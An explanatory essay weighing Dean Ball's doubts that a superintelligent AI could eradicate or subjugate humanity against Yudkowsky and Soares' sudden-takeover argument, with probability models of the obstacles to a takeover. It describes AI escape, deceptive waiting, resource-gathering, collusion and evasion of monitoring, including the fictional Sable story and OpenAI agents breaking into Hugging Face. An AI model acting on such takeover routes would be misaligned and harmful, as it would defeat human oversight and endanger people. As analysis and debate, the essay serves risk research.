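# Could an AI system wipe out or subjugate humanity? The scenarios Dean Ball doubts

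## The question, the people and the kinds of scenario

Some AI researchers believe a sufficiently advanced AI could kill everyone or take permanent control of humanity. Others think no machine could do either, however intelligent. The worry is about as old as computing: Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all voiced it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. It reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him.

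Dean Ball had already made the sceptical case in *2023*, a March 2026 essay named after the year in which he formed his views. He doubted that any AI system, no matter how smart, could "eradicate or enslave humanity in the ways imagined by the doomers". ("Doomers" is the common, slightly mocking name for people who expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe.) He thought that even an AI system that wanted to take over the world, and faced no safeguards designed for AI, would fail. He has since revised part of that position.

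A good deal of policy depends on whether Ball was right. His main opponent in the essay was Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who has argued that governments should be willing to bomb data centres that defy a global ban on AI development. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, a superintelligent system masters molecular nanoengineering, the construction of working machines from individual molecules, and uses it to take over the world. Ball wrote that he disagreed with this technical claim more fundamentally than with the bombing. He would also support banning AI development if he thought an AI system could go from roughly today's knowledge of nanoengineering to full mastery overnight. He did not say that only this could change his mind, but his opposition to a ban rests in large part on a checkable factual belief about what intelligence can achieve and how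 fast.

Ball worked for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, from 2022 to 2024, and then founded the newsletter Hyperdimensional. In 2025 he spent five months in the White House, where he was the main staff writer of the US government's AI Action Plan, as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours put it when it interviewed him for its podcast. He became head of Strategic Futures at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on 6 July 2026, the starting date that Graves and Bodach (2026) gave in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*. The employer is an interest the reader should know of. OpenAI builds the systems in dispute, a ban would end its main business, and it hired Ball while preparing for a stock-market listing, as The Next Web reported in *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump's AI-policy architect* (2026). The March essay predates the job, and his more worried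 statements follow it. (Philip Ball, a science writer who published pieces on AI doom in autumn 2026, is a different person.)

### What the terms mean

An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal by itself, using software tools. Alignment is how reliably a system holds to the values and aims its makers intended, and a misaligned system does not reliably hold to them. In a takeover, AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, by force or otherwise.

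Superintelligence usually means AI that is better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. Ball expects it to arrive, and told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the chance of this happening within 20 years was above 80 per cent. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's introduction to its position, uses a stronger definition, AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones". Part of the dispute comes from the difference between these definitions. AI that meets the stronger one could presumably defeat humanity, because it would already have greater military capacity. Ball questions whether AI that is only better at mental work would gain military and economic power as a result.

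Official documents tend to speak of "loss of control" instead, and they disagree about what it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for AI systems operating outside anyone's control where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a similar test, that there be no clear path to regaining control. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is far looser and includes a system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, compared these and other definitions and proposed a scale with three degrees, based on how many people an event harms, how badly, and how hard it is to stop:

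- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, which people can still contain, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be.

In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, his first post at OpenAI, took the incident as proof that agents can stray outside their assigned work, and can use what other agents have found to do things their operators neither foresaw nor approved. A rogue agent is one that acts outside what any human authorised, so the term already describes something real. On Stix and colleagues' scale, though, the incident probably counts as a deviation. It is much stronger evidence about how agents behave than about whether they could keep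 control away from people determined to get it back.

The scenarios also differ in their outcomes. People who talk about "doom" may mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, as Axios noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Eradication is the death of all humans. Under subjugation, humans survive but cannot overrule AI systems on what matters to them. Ball's word "enslave" is narrower than subjugation, because people can lose the power to decide without being forced to work.

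Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in work, government and culture, without an uprising. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls humans disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich or even grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an apparently wealthy economy, which could end in extinction. Gradual disempowerment is thus a process that could lead to eradication or subjugation.

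Kulveit and colleagues count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies from it. This wider definition matters when interpreting Ball's conclusion in March that "AI existential risk is highly unlikely". His argument for this concerns an AI system that sets out to take over, and he conceded a few lines later that it was not an answer to "anything close to all AI risk scenarios".

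### Harm by AI and harm by people using AI

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts events involving AI that kill all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intended to kill. Andrew Critch is an AI researcher at Berkeley. Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician who announced, just after receiving a Fields Medal in 2026, that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. They class an event as unintentional if nobody intended to kill, and otherwise by whether the intention belonged to a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. An attack meant for some people that ends up killing nearly everyone still counts as intentional.

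The five categories cover every case, and a scenario that fits several goes into the earliest one. AI comes last, so a war that states begin and automated weapons finish goes under states. Only one of the five categories consists of killing that an AI intends, and Ball's essay is about that category. The classification covers only killing, so it excludes subjugation, and Critch and Tsimerman say they also leave out extinction through falling birth rates.

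A real case may involve both kinds of harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists a deliberate human decision to release a highly autonomous system as one way of losing control. A person would then start the disaster and an AI would continue it. Ball treats misuse as a separate and serious danger. He expects malicious use of AI to cause deaths, possibly on a catastrophic scale, and he told 80,000 Hours that holding a terrorist liable after a pandemic was not a solution.

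### Four families of scenario

In a sudden takeover, a superintelligence with the wrong goals defeats humanity before people can respond. Bensinger and colleagues, who hold the best-known position of this kind, expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods.

A takeover could also come after people have handed most of the work to AI systems. A commenter on Ball's essay imagined billions of robots doing all physical labour while AI systems performed every mental task of economic value. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball for 80,000 Hours, suggested a military version, in which AI already directs most of a country's forces and only needs to keep that control.

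Gradual disempowerment does not require AI to seize power at any one moment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes it as unintentional, caused by many systems, and without a single defining event. It does require continued progress in AI, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, identifies uninterrupted improvement as an assumption they share.

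People might also seize power with the help of AI that does exactly as they ask. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball called the concentration of power the largest and most serious category of long-run risk. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers. He argued that autonomous weapons, automated offices and revenue from data centres might remove that need, and that citizens could be losing power even while they continued to vote.

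The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives the system access and opportunity. Access and opportunity consist of money and computing power, the ability to act in the physical world, and people who cooperate or fail to intervene. The reader who answered Ball also thought a takeover unlikely until AI systems could do all economically relevant work, including building the machines that make advanced chips, largely because without that ability they could not sustain themselves after a takeover.

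| Requirement | Sudden takeover by superintelligence | Takeover after people hand over the work | Gradual disempowerment | Seizure of power by people using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Far above human level in science and strategy, reached before defences adapt | Enough to do nearly all economically relevant work | Better or cheaper than people in most roles; no sudden jump | Enough to replace soldiers, police and officials |
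| Motive | AI goals that conflict with human survival or control | The same, possibly hidden while people extend the AI's role | None on the AI's part; competition between firms and states is enough | Human ambition; the AI only has to obey |
| Money and computing power | The AI must obtain more, or achieve a great deal with what it has | People have already supplied both | Firms and states supply both in the course of business | The group already controls them, or captures them |
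| Physical reach | New technology, or people who act for the AI | Robots, factories and weapons that people built and connected | Ordinary automation, spreading over years | Autonomous weapons and surveillance under the group's command |
| Human cooperation or failure to stop it | People notice too late or cannot coordinate a response | People grant control willingly and cannot take it back | People keep choosing AI over human labour and judgement | Some insiders help; institutions fail to resist |
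| Survival without human labour | Necessary soon after eradication if the AI is to last; less urgent if humans survive and work | Largely in place before the takeover | Grows along the way | Unnecessary while some people still work for the rulers |

The strength of an objection varies between the columns of this table. Doubts about how much a system can work out by thinking alone count heavily against a sudden takeover, in which the AI would need the most ability and have the least time. They count less against a takeover after a handover. As the reader pointed out, humans already build chip-making machines and run economies without superhuman foresight, so AI systems that matched them could do the same. These doubts have little force against the other two families of scenario.

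AI systems that reliably shared their makers' aims would have no motive for a takeover, early or late. Kulveit and colleagues maintain that this would not be enough to stop gradual disempowerment, because the pressure comes from competition and not from disobedient systems. Alignment would not rule out dictatorship either, since a would-be dictator would want an obedient AI. Ball spends much of his effort on these last two kinds of scenario. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he urged an audience at Harvard to reject what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will inevitably displace humans as the force behind society.

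### Possible and unlikely

A possible scenario can still be very unlikely if it needs several conditions to hold together. As an illustration, suppose a takeover had six independent requirements, each with a 50 per cent chance of holding. The chance of all six holding would be about 1.6 per cent. Ball reasons along these lines when he says that his confidence comes from the combination of obstacles and not from any one of them. The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a system able to plan a takeover would probably also be good at earning money and persuading people. If the six requirements always held or failed together, the chance would be 50 per cent.

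Separate routes, by contrast, raise the total probability. If each of the four families had a 2 per cent chance, again independently, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.98⁴, or nearly 8 per cent. Ruling out the sudden takeover completely would lower that to about 6 per cent.

The strength of the sceptic's claim also matters. Ball said that "If anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is false. As a universal claim, it would be false even if superintelligence had a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. Ball's essay also makes the stronger claim that the danger is too small to justify drastic policy, which takes much more to show.

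Whether the probability of extinction is small enough to ignore depends on the proposed response. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) considered whether mathematicians should work on AI safety. He calculated that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent would save more than eight million lives in expectation, one thousandth of the world's population. This makes a strong case for moving some mathematicians to the problem even if extinction is improbable. A ban on AI development would mean giving up far more, including any lives that better medicine might have saved, so the case for it depends much more on how likely extinction is and how far a ban would lower that probability.

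## The case for a sudden takeover by superintelligence

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, call for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence because they expect it to kill everyone. Much about the future of AI is hard to predict, but they think it is easy to predict that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025).

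Most of the reasoning is older than the book. A critical review in Lawfare placed the book in a line of works that includes *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom asked what would happen if one AI project got so far ahead that nobody could stop it, a position he called a decisive strategic advantage. Yudkowsky took the case to a mass audience in a March 2023 article for TIME. He thought survival was possible in principle but would take preparation and scientific insights that nobody yet has.

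The argument runs as follows.

1. Training gives an AI goals that nobody chose. This assumes that a superintelligence would have fairly stable goals, and that they would differ from human ones by enough to be dangerous.
2. Most goals make resources useful and shutdown costly, so the AI comes into conflict with people. This assumes that the AI plans far ahead and pursues its goals without much restraint.
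3. An agent far smarter than people finds ways to win that they cannot foresee. This assumes that such ways exist, that intelligence is what it takes to find and use them, and that the AI can do so before anyone stops it.
4. Humanity gets no second try. This assumes that the defeat would be permanent, and that experience with weaker systems would not prepare people well enough to avoid it.

### Where the goals come from and what they lead to

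Developers train an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing in its aims line by line. They cannot tell from those numbers what its aims are. Different aims can produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour later. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. People evolved a taste for sugar because it supplied energy, but later invented sweeteners that supply almost none.

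Katja Grace (2022) argued in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that the goals an AI learns might differ little from the intended ones. She observed that AI systems that learn to draw faces from examples rarely leave out the nose. If they learned human values equally well, the remaining error might be no worse than the differences between people's values. She allowed for one bad exception, an AI that understands its situation and only pretends to share its makers' aims.

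The conflict with people follows from instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals give an agent reason to seek resources and avoid shutdown. Steve Omohundro listed several such drives in 2008 and Bostrom later named the idea, according to the You On AI Encyclopedia's *Instrumental Convergence*. The usual example, also found in AISafety.info's *What is instrumental convergence*, is an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. Money, influence and better technology would help it make more of them, and would help with almost any other goal too, just as people who want very different things tend to want money.

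Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* puts this more formally. For each goal Yₖ among many possible goals Y₁, Y₂ and so on, an agent would select a policy πₖ to achieve it. If the best policies for most goals fall into the same class X, such as "policies that acquire computing power", then X is a convergent strategy. The AI does not have to value power for its own sake, just as a traveller needs no separate urge to buy plane tickets. But the *Instrumental convergence* article on the Alignment Forum explains that an AI will see computing power as useful only if it knows that it is a program and that it achieves more when it has more computing power to run on.

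The definition concerns the best policy for each goal, so it applies most directly to an agent that always does whatever serves its goal best. Grace noted that no physical system can quite do that, because the calculation is intractable. Real systems lie somewhere on a scale that starts with a thermostat. An AI that runs a supermarket chain could plan cleverly for the chain without ever considering whether world domination would help sales. A short deadline can also remove the reason to gather resources. Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game has no reason to use that time raising money for lessons. Grace called these gaps in the argument and thought that some could probably be filled. Companies want AI that can pursue a long project unsupervised, which pushes systems some way up the scale, but buyers also have reason to avoid a system that pursues its goal at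 everyone else's expense.

### Predicting defeat without predicting the moves

Critics often ask how exactly the AI would win. Yudkowsky and Soares think they can predict the result without knowing how it would happen. A beginner playing a chess master can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. A player who could predict all the master's moves would be a master too. In TIME, Yudkowsky gave the example of a ten-year-old playing the chess program Stockfish 15. He and Soares expect a superintelligence to beat humanity as easily as such programs beat the best human players.

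In chess the inference is sound, and the Elo rating system shows why. A player's expected score against an opponent rated D points higher is 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)). When a casual player rated 1,100 faces a program rated 3,500, D is 2,400 and the casual player's expected score is about one in a million. We can predict the result without knowing the moves because the ratings summarise the results of many earlier games with the same rules and starting position.

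There is no such record for a fight for control of the world. Evidence that the AI is stronger has to come from other tasks, such as science, hacking or persuasion, and the two sides disagree about whether excelling at those would enable it to defeat humanity. If "stronger" means "more able to defeat humanity", the chess argument's conclusion only restates its premise. MIRI's definition of superintelligence comes close to this because it includes military capacity.

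The starting position matters too, because humanity would begin with nearly all the land, factories and armies. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, the computational physicist who writes as titotal tested how far extra pieces could make up for weaker play. He had a rating of about 1,100 and played Stockfish, a program no human can beat on equal terms, with some of its pieces removed. He won 2 per cent of games when it lacked a rook, about half when it lacked two bishops, and 90 per cent when it lacked its queen.

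However, Stockfish chooses its moves as if its opponent will play well, so it does little to set traps for a weak one. Commenters on the experiment pointed to LeelaQueenOdds, a program that exploits human mistakes. It starts without its queen, yet one reader who tried it lost badly from a position that should have been an easy win. A large lead in resources would probably protect humanity too, but less well against an AI that understood how people make mistakes.

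An AI also wouldn't have to be better than humans at everything. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes positions that the chess program misjudges, even though it beats every human player. This answers part of Ball's complaint that his opponents treat intelligence as omnipotence. For the argument to work, an AI must be good enough at the things that decide the contest, but the argument doesn't specify what those are.

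Chess may also mislead us about how much the number of people matters, because a crowd of players is hardly stronger than its best member. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* imagines all the world's grandmasters choosing one move a day together against AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game in under 24 hours, and predicts that they would lose. Developing technology depends more on how many people are working on it. The Manhattan Project, as Grace pointed out, took a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people alive, worked on it.

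### The 11th century against the 21st

Yudkowsky's TIME article also compared a conflict with superintelligence to "the 11th century trying to fight the 21st century". A medieval army would lose to a modern one, and its commanders could not have foreseen how, because radar and guided missiles depend on physics they had never heard of. A side with much better technology can win by means the other side has no concept of, so being unable to think of a way to lose is little reassurance.

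The gap between modern and medieval technology does not show that intelligence alone produces advanced technology. People today have little or no advantage over their medieval ancestors in natural ability, but they have a thousand years of accumulated discoveries, and the factories and organisations to use them. Grace contrasted a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, with an average American, who can order drinks from across the ocean. Much of the American's power comes from other people's intelligence, and an AI somewhat smarter than one person would not automatically match a whole society.

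Grace thought AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing what humanity already knows and at working together. Yudkowsky asked readers to picture an entire alien civilisation "thinking at millions of times human speeds", rather than a single clever individual. At a million times human speed, a thousand years of thinking takes less than nine hours. But getting from the 11th century to the 21st also required people to build instruments, smelt metals and run experiments, and faster thinking does not speed these up by the same factor. Ball made this point by imagining a child with an IQ of 1,000 brought up by Aristotle. He doubts the child would invent modern science.

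### The falling apple and the molecular machines

Ball singled out two of Yudkowsky's claims as exaggerated. One, as Ball describes it, is that a superintelligence could infer the theory of relativity from a few still frames of a falling apple. Yudkowsky's original wording, in the short story *That Alien Message* (2008), is weaker. By the third frame, a superintelligence would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "as a hypothesis", but it might still consider Newton's theory more likely.

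The story is about how much a mind could learn from very little data. The stars begin to flicker in a code, one bit per second. Humanity, much cleverer in the story than in reality, receives about four million bits, has ten years to think before the next batch, and gradually works out the physics of the senders' universe. Yudkowsky argues mathematically that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. In principle, then, n bits could single out one possibility among 2ⁿ, though human scientists come nowhere near that limit. Even a short video contains millions of bits.

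In a reply, titotal argued that most of those bits would be useless for finding the laws of gravity. The twenty-first frame of a falling apple adds little to the first twenty. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on them with roughly ten billion times as much force, so no webcam could detect the attraction. On film the apples fall side by side, which seems to be evidence against the idea that masses attract each other. The evidence for Einstein over Newton came from precise measurements of Mercury's orbit and of starlight passing near the Sun. titotal also invited readers to work out the laws of physics from a picture of an apple and a picture of grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics, made without using either theory of gravity.

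He conceded that a superintelligence might write down Einstein's equations while playing with mathematics. Yudkowsky's sentence could well be true if read that way, but it would imply much less. An AI with a long list of possible theories still has to find out which is right before it can build anything that depends on the answer.

The other claim is that a superintelligence could design a molecular sequence and bootstrap from there to molecular nanotechnology. This claim matters more because Ball's opposition to a ban rests largely on rejecting it. The TIME article states it in one sentence and offers no calculation. *That Alien Message* contains an early fictional version, in which humans do this within three days of the senders' time. Those three days give the humans half a billion years to think, so they think about 60 billion times faster than the senders, a far greater advantage than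 the one described in the TIME article. Even so, they depend on experiments the senders have already done, reading the senders' physics papers and learning more from the results than the senders did.

### What the book treats as essential

The book's case doesn't depend on the apple or any particular invention. The online supplement discusses possible technologies at length in its *Resources for Chapter 6*, and MIRI describes the supplement as covering background and details that "weren't essential to the book". Speed is part of the main argument, since the chapter itself, "We'd Lose", covers how an AI inside a computer could threaten people at all and whether it would need a long time to gain a decisive technological lead.

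The book also tells a story that its publisher describes as "one possible extinction scenario". A fictional company trains an AI, Sable, without understanding its goals. Sable escapes the company's control and secretly gathers money, computing power and human helpers. It causes a pandemic that leaves the survivors dependent on AI, and humanity dies out once the machines no longer need people. Sable relies on human labour for much of the story, so its takeover is much slower than the overnight leap that Ball attacks.

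Because each route is only an illustration, the argument can still hold if one of them turns out to be impossible. But at least one route has to work, and a sudden takeover requires one that works quickly. If every route required years of laboratory work and construction, people would have time to notice and respond. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a reader's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized the argument as "completely abstract", and Lawfare's reviewers listed whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed among the questions the book leaves open. The criticism is partly fair. A general argument can make defeat plausible without specifying a route, but it gives little help in estimating how likely defeat is or how long it would take.

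### Only one try

People usually learn to control a technology by getting it wrong and trying again. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that with superintelligence, "you do not get to learn from your mistakes, because you are dead". The book compares controlling superintelligence to a space mission. In his review, Adler gave the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which cost more than a hundred million dollars and seems to have crashed because its engineers had not perfectly anticipated the conditions it would meet.

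Yudkowsky returned to the subject in May 2026 with the example of another Mars probe, Viking 1. In 1982 its controllers sent it a software update to look after its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive another update to fix the mistake. Being able to correct mistakes had made the mission safer, but it did not help once a mistake had removed that ability. People would face the same problem with an AI that prevented them from changing it or switching it off.

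Yudkowsky claims that people can learn only from experiments they survive, meaning experiments on AI that could not have killed everyone, and that an AI may behave differently once it can kill everyone. Similarly, lending a man ten dollars doesn't show whether he is fit to look after a billion. Critics have sometimes taken this argument to mean that experiments with weaker AI teach nothing, but Yudkowsky denies ever having thought so.

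In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied that humans do sometimes get difficult things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. They might also catch a weaker AI attempting a takeover and learn from that. Yudkowsky thinks the conditions will not be similar enough, because the change from a harmless AI to one that could take over is much greater than the change from NASA's test chambers to space, and NASA understood space far better than anyone understands the inside of an AI. A capable AI might also recognise that it was still too weak to succeed, and wait.

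Having only one attempt does not by itself make failure likely. If each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success, five independent attempts give a 97 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, so having only one greatly increases the risk of failure. The limit hardly matters if each attempt has a 99 per cent chance. The rest of the argument therefore has to show that failure is likely.

An AI planning a takeover might have only one try too, since a failed attempt could lead people to shut it down. In Yudkowsky's own example of the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that failed to keep Germany out in 1940, both sides took a great risk and one of them won. The risks are still unequal with AI, because another system could try later if a takeover failed, but people could not recover from a successful one.

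## Dean Ball's case that a takeover would fail, and how it changed in 2026

In *2023*, Ball agrees with Yudkowsky that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves, and accepts that this will probably happen within a decade. By most accounts, humans still learn from far fewer examples than neural networks do, and a language model needs trillions of lines of code to become a competent programmer. Ball does not rely on these present weaknesses. He finds that argument less interesting because no known law of physics makes human efficiency the limit. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about how much a more intelligent machine could do.

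### Intelligence, knowledge and experiment

Ball defines intelligence as the ability to extract patterns from data. The smarter of two people is usually the one who finds a pattern that fits the data better, or who finds it in less time or from fewer observations. Ball distinguishes intelligence from knowledge. He thinks Aristotle was more intelligent than he is, but he is confident that he would beat Aristotle on a standardised test of biology or physics, two fields that Aristotle helped to found.

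Ball defines intelligence narrowly. An AI system might also run as thousands of copies, work without rest and pass whatever one copy learns to all the others. These advantages are not intelligence in Ball's sense, so an argument about the limits of intelligence does not cover them.

Ball thinks that even a gifted child brought up by Aristotle would fail to invent modern science, because first principles explain only so much. This is convincing up to a point, but unlike the child, a language model starts with a large part of what people have written down. Earlier in the essay, Ball himself describes language models as something like human knowledge gaining the ability to act.

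A blogger's reply, *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* (2026), agrees with Ball about the child but proposes a different comparison, an alien mind far more capable than any human that sits in a data centre with much of humanity's recorded knowledge while the rest of the world stands still. It runs 10,000 copies of itself, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, so it does about 274 years' worth of thinking every day. The blogger expects many discoveries to come from combining fields that no single person has mastered. One example is the theory that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, which emerged when a physicist applied nuclear trace analysis to a layer of clay that palaeontologists had studied for years.

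That example also supports Ball's argument, because the physicist had to analyse the clay. The alien might think of the asteroid on its first day, but in a frozen world it could confirm the idea only if someone had already taken the right measurements.

In Ball's other thought experiment, a planet with mountains but no water is about to gain an atmosphere and rain. Someone shows a superintelligent AI a map of the planet and asks exactly where every river, lake and ocean will be in 50 years. Ball maintains that no computation could produce the answer faster than the real process unfolds, so the AI would have to wait the 50 years. He takes this from the scientist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which holds that nobody can know the outcome of some processes without letting them run.

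Ball's argument depends heavily on the word "exactly". A good map would largely answer the easier question of roughly where the water will collect, which Ball sets aside. Settlers would need only that rough answer, and they could dig a canal if a river failed to appear. Seizing power is similar, since a general can win a battle without predicting where each soldier will stand.

Cells, ecosystems and economies are complex systems too. People rarely come to understand them better by thinking harder, and learn mainly through experiments in science and start-ups in business. Ball argues that both take time and often a lot of money, and that no amount of intelligence removes the need for them. He has therefore long promoted automated laboratories that could run thousands of experiments in parallel, and he has written them into public policy. If governments and companies build these laboratories,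 his own argument becomes weaker. An AI would still need experiments, but it could run them much faster than if it had to persuade people to do the work.

Some knowledge is also hard to obtain. Ball's example is the chip manufacturer TSMC. Taiwanese law forbids making some of the company's information public. Other knowledge is tacit, meaning that nobody can write it down, and no single employee has all of it. Ball regards this as a restatement of the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that the knowledge in an economy is scattered among its people, so no central planner can collect it.

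### Four obstacles to a takeover

Ball concludes that taking over the world involves too many steps that run into one of four obstacles. Some steps require capital, and others require dealing with complex systems that even a superintelligence would find hard to predict. Some depend on esoteric or deliberately hidden knowledge, which nobody can deduce from first principles. Many pass through systems and procedures with built-in human oversight.

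He thinks these obstacles would stop even a misaligned AI that faced no safeguards designed for AI, so his conclusion does not depend on anybody solving alignment. He does assume that ordinary protections, such as bank checks, police and armies, remain in place.

His premises support a long delay better than they support failure. It takes time to run experiments, earn money, and acquire or rebuild a company's tacit knowledge, but people have done all of these things, and the delay doesn't mean an AI never could. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ball used the point about delay more cautiously, to dispute "overnight scenarios" of takeover. He said that new technology spreads slowly and owners are slow to replace expensive equipment, but that people will eventually connect AI to many physical systems, and to far more of them in 20 years than today. If so, some of the obstacles to a takeover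 get smaller every year.

### Multiplying the obstacles

Ball's argument relies on the combined effect of these obstacles. If an AI has the same chance *p* of getting past each of four independent obstacles, its chance of getting past all four is *p*⁴. With *n* independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*⁴)ⁿ. The figures in this table are illustrations, not estimates of the real chances.

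| Assumption | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent obstacles, 10% chance of passing each | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Independent obstacles, 50% chance of passing each | 6% | 48% |
| Independent obstacles, 90% chance of passing each | 66% | Over 99.9% |
| One shared factor: half the time 90% at each obstacle, otherwise 10% | 33% | 50% |

If an AI has a 50 per cent chance of passing each of four obstacles, it is unlikely to succeed in a single attempt, as Ball says, but ten attempts give it close to an even chance. The result is extremely sensitive to how hard each obstacle is to pass. The chance of passing a single obstacle is nine times higher in the third row than in the first, but the chance of passing all four is more than six thousand times higher. We therefore learn little from counting obstacles until we know roughly how hard they are to pass.

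The last row drops the assumption that the obstacles are independent. The average chance of overcoming each one is still 50 per cent, but a single underlying factor, such as whether the AI is much better than people at persuading and deceiving, now affects all four. A single attempt then succeeds about 33 per cent of the time, over five times as often as with independent obstacles. Further attempts add less, because an AI that lacks the decisive ability on its first attempt will still lack it on its tenth. Such a factor is plausible because skill at persuasion could help the AI get money, secrets and official approval.

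The dependence between obstacles could also support Ball's case. Making a lot of money in a short time attracts the attention of banks, tax authorities and the police, so getting past the first obstacle might make the fourth harder to pass. If success at one obstacle usually led to failure at another, the chance of passing all four could be well below 6 per cent. Ball's "high confidence" depends on how the obstacles interact, but he doesn't say how he thinks they do.

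The number of takeover attempts depends on how people respond when one fails. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, but it released its next leading model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Those agents were not trying to take over the world, and people would presumably react more strongly to an AI that was. But one company's pause does not stop the others, and a second attempt could come from another developer's system.

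### Better than people is enough

Most of Ball's critics reply that an AI would only have to be better than people at whatever decides the contest. *What if superintelligence is just weak* (2026), a post responding to his essay, compares AI to a tiger cub. The cub's owner should ask what the animal will be able to do in a year, since it will not need unlimited powers to kill them.

The blogger who described the frozen world applies the same standard to complex systems, arguing that people change the world all the time without perfect predictions, so we should worry once an AI handles complexity better than people do. One reader who replied to Ball's essay thought an AI would only need to be a very skilled manipulator, taking power as a human dictator does but far more effectively.

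This reply succeeds against Ball's argument as he worded it. He says that "intelligence is neither omniscience nor omnipotence," but no dictator in history has had either, and some took over large countries anyway. They needed money, faced crowds and rivals they could not predict, lacked secrets that others held, and had to get past officials whose job was to stop them, so the four obstacles evidently don't defeat everyone who meets them.

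Ball has several possible answers. The first is that nobody has ever conquered the whole world, though many have tried, often starting with an army and a treasury. Taking over one country usually leaves others to resist, and it relies on supporters who expect to share in the victory.

He could also ask what "better than people" means. An AI that outperforms any single person would still have to outperform governments and companies with millions of members, which will have AI systems of their own. *What if superintelligence is just weak* treats this as a separate and poor argument, because misaligned systems might cooperate with each other, evade monitoring or hide their reasoning. If so, the case for a takeover depends on how AI systems would treat one another, which the tiger cub analogy doesn't cover.

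Perhaps his best answer is that an AI plotting in secret has less freedom to make mistakes. People manage complex systems without perfect predictions because they can get things wrong and try again. One visible mistake could expose the AI, so it would need better predictions than a person doing the same work openly. This supports Ball's case for as long as the AI has to hide and people can still switch it off. The point is much weaker once AI systems run factories and armies with human permission, because they could then learn by trial and error through their ordinary work.

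A commenter on the post objected that Ball's reasoning would equally prove that humans cannot cause human extinction. The objection helps show that the obstacles Ball describes are highest for an attacker who starts with nothing. They are lower for a government with nuclear weapons, which already has the capital, secrets and authority.

The post's author at first described Ball as totally ruling out extinction, but changed this to "highly unlikely" after another commenter protested. The correction makes Ball's position easier to defend, because critics now have to show that the routes to extinction are likely to work, not just that one might.

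### Room for mistakes

Ball concludes that if a misaligned AI could not take over, people could get alignment wrong and improve it later. He expects them to keep making small improvements without reaching a final solution, and he rejects Yudkowsky's view that they must succeed on the first try. By the end of 2023 he also thought that language models seemed easier to align than humans. He compared alignment to a car's powertrain rather than its airbags, because a model has to be trustworthy before anyone can use it for much. He therefore expected companies to improve alignment for commercial reasons.

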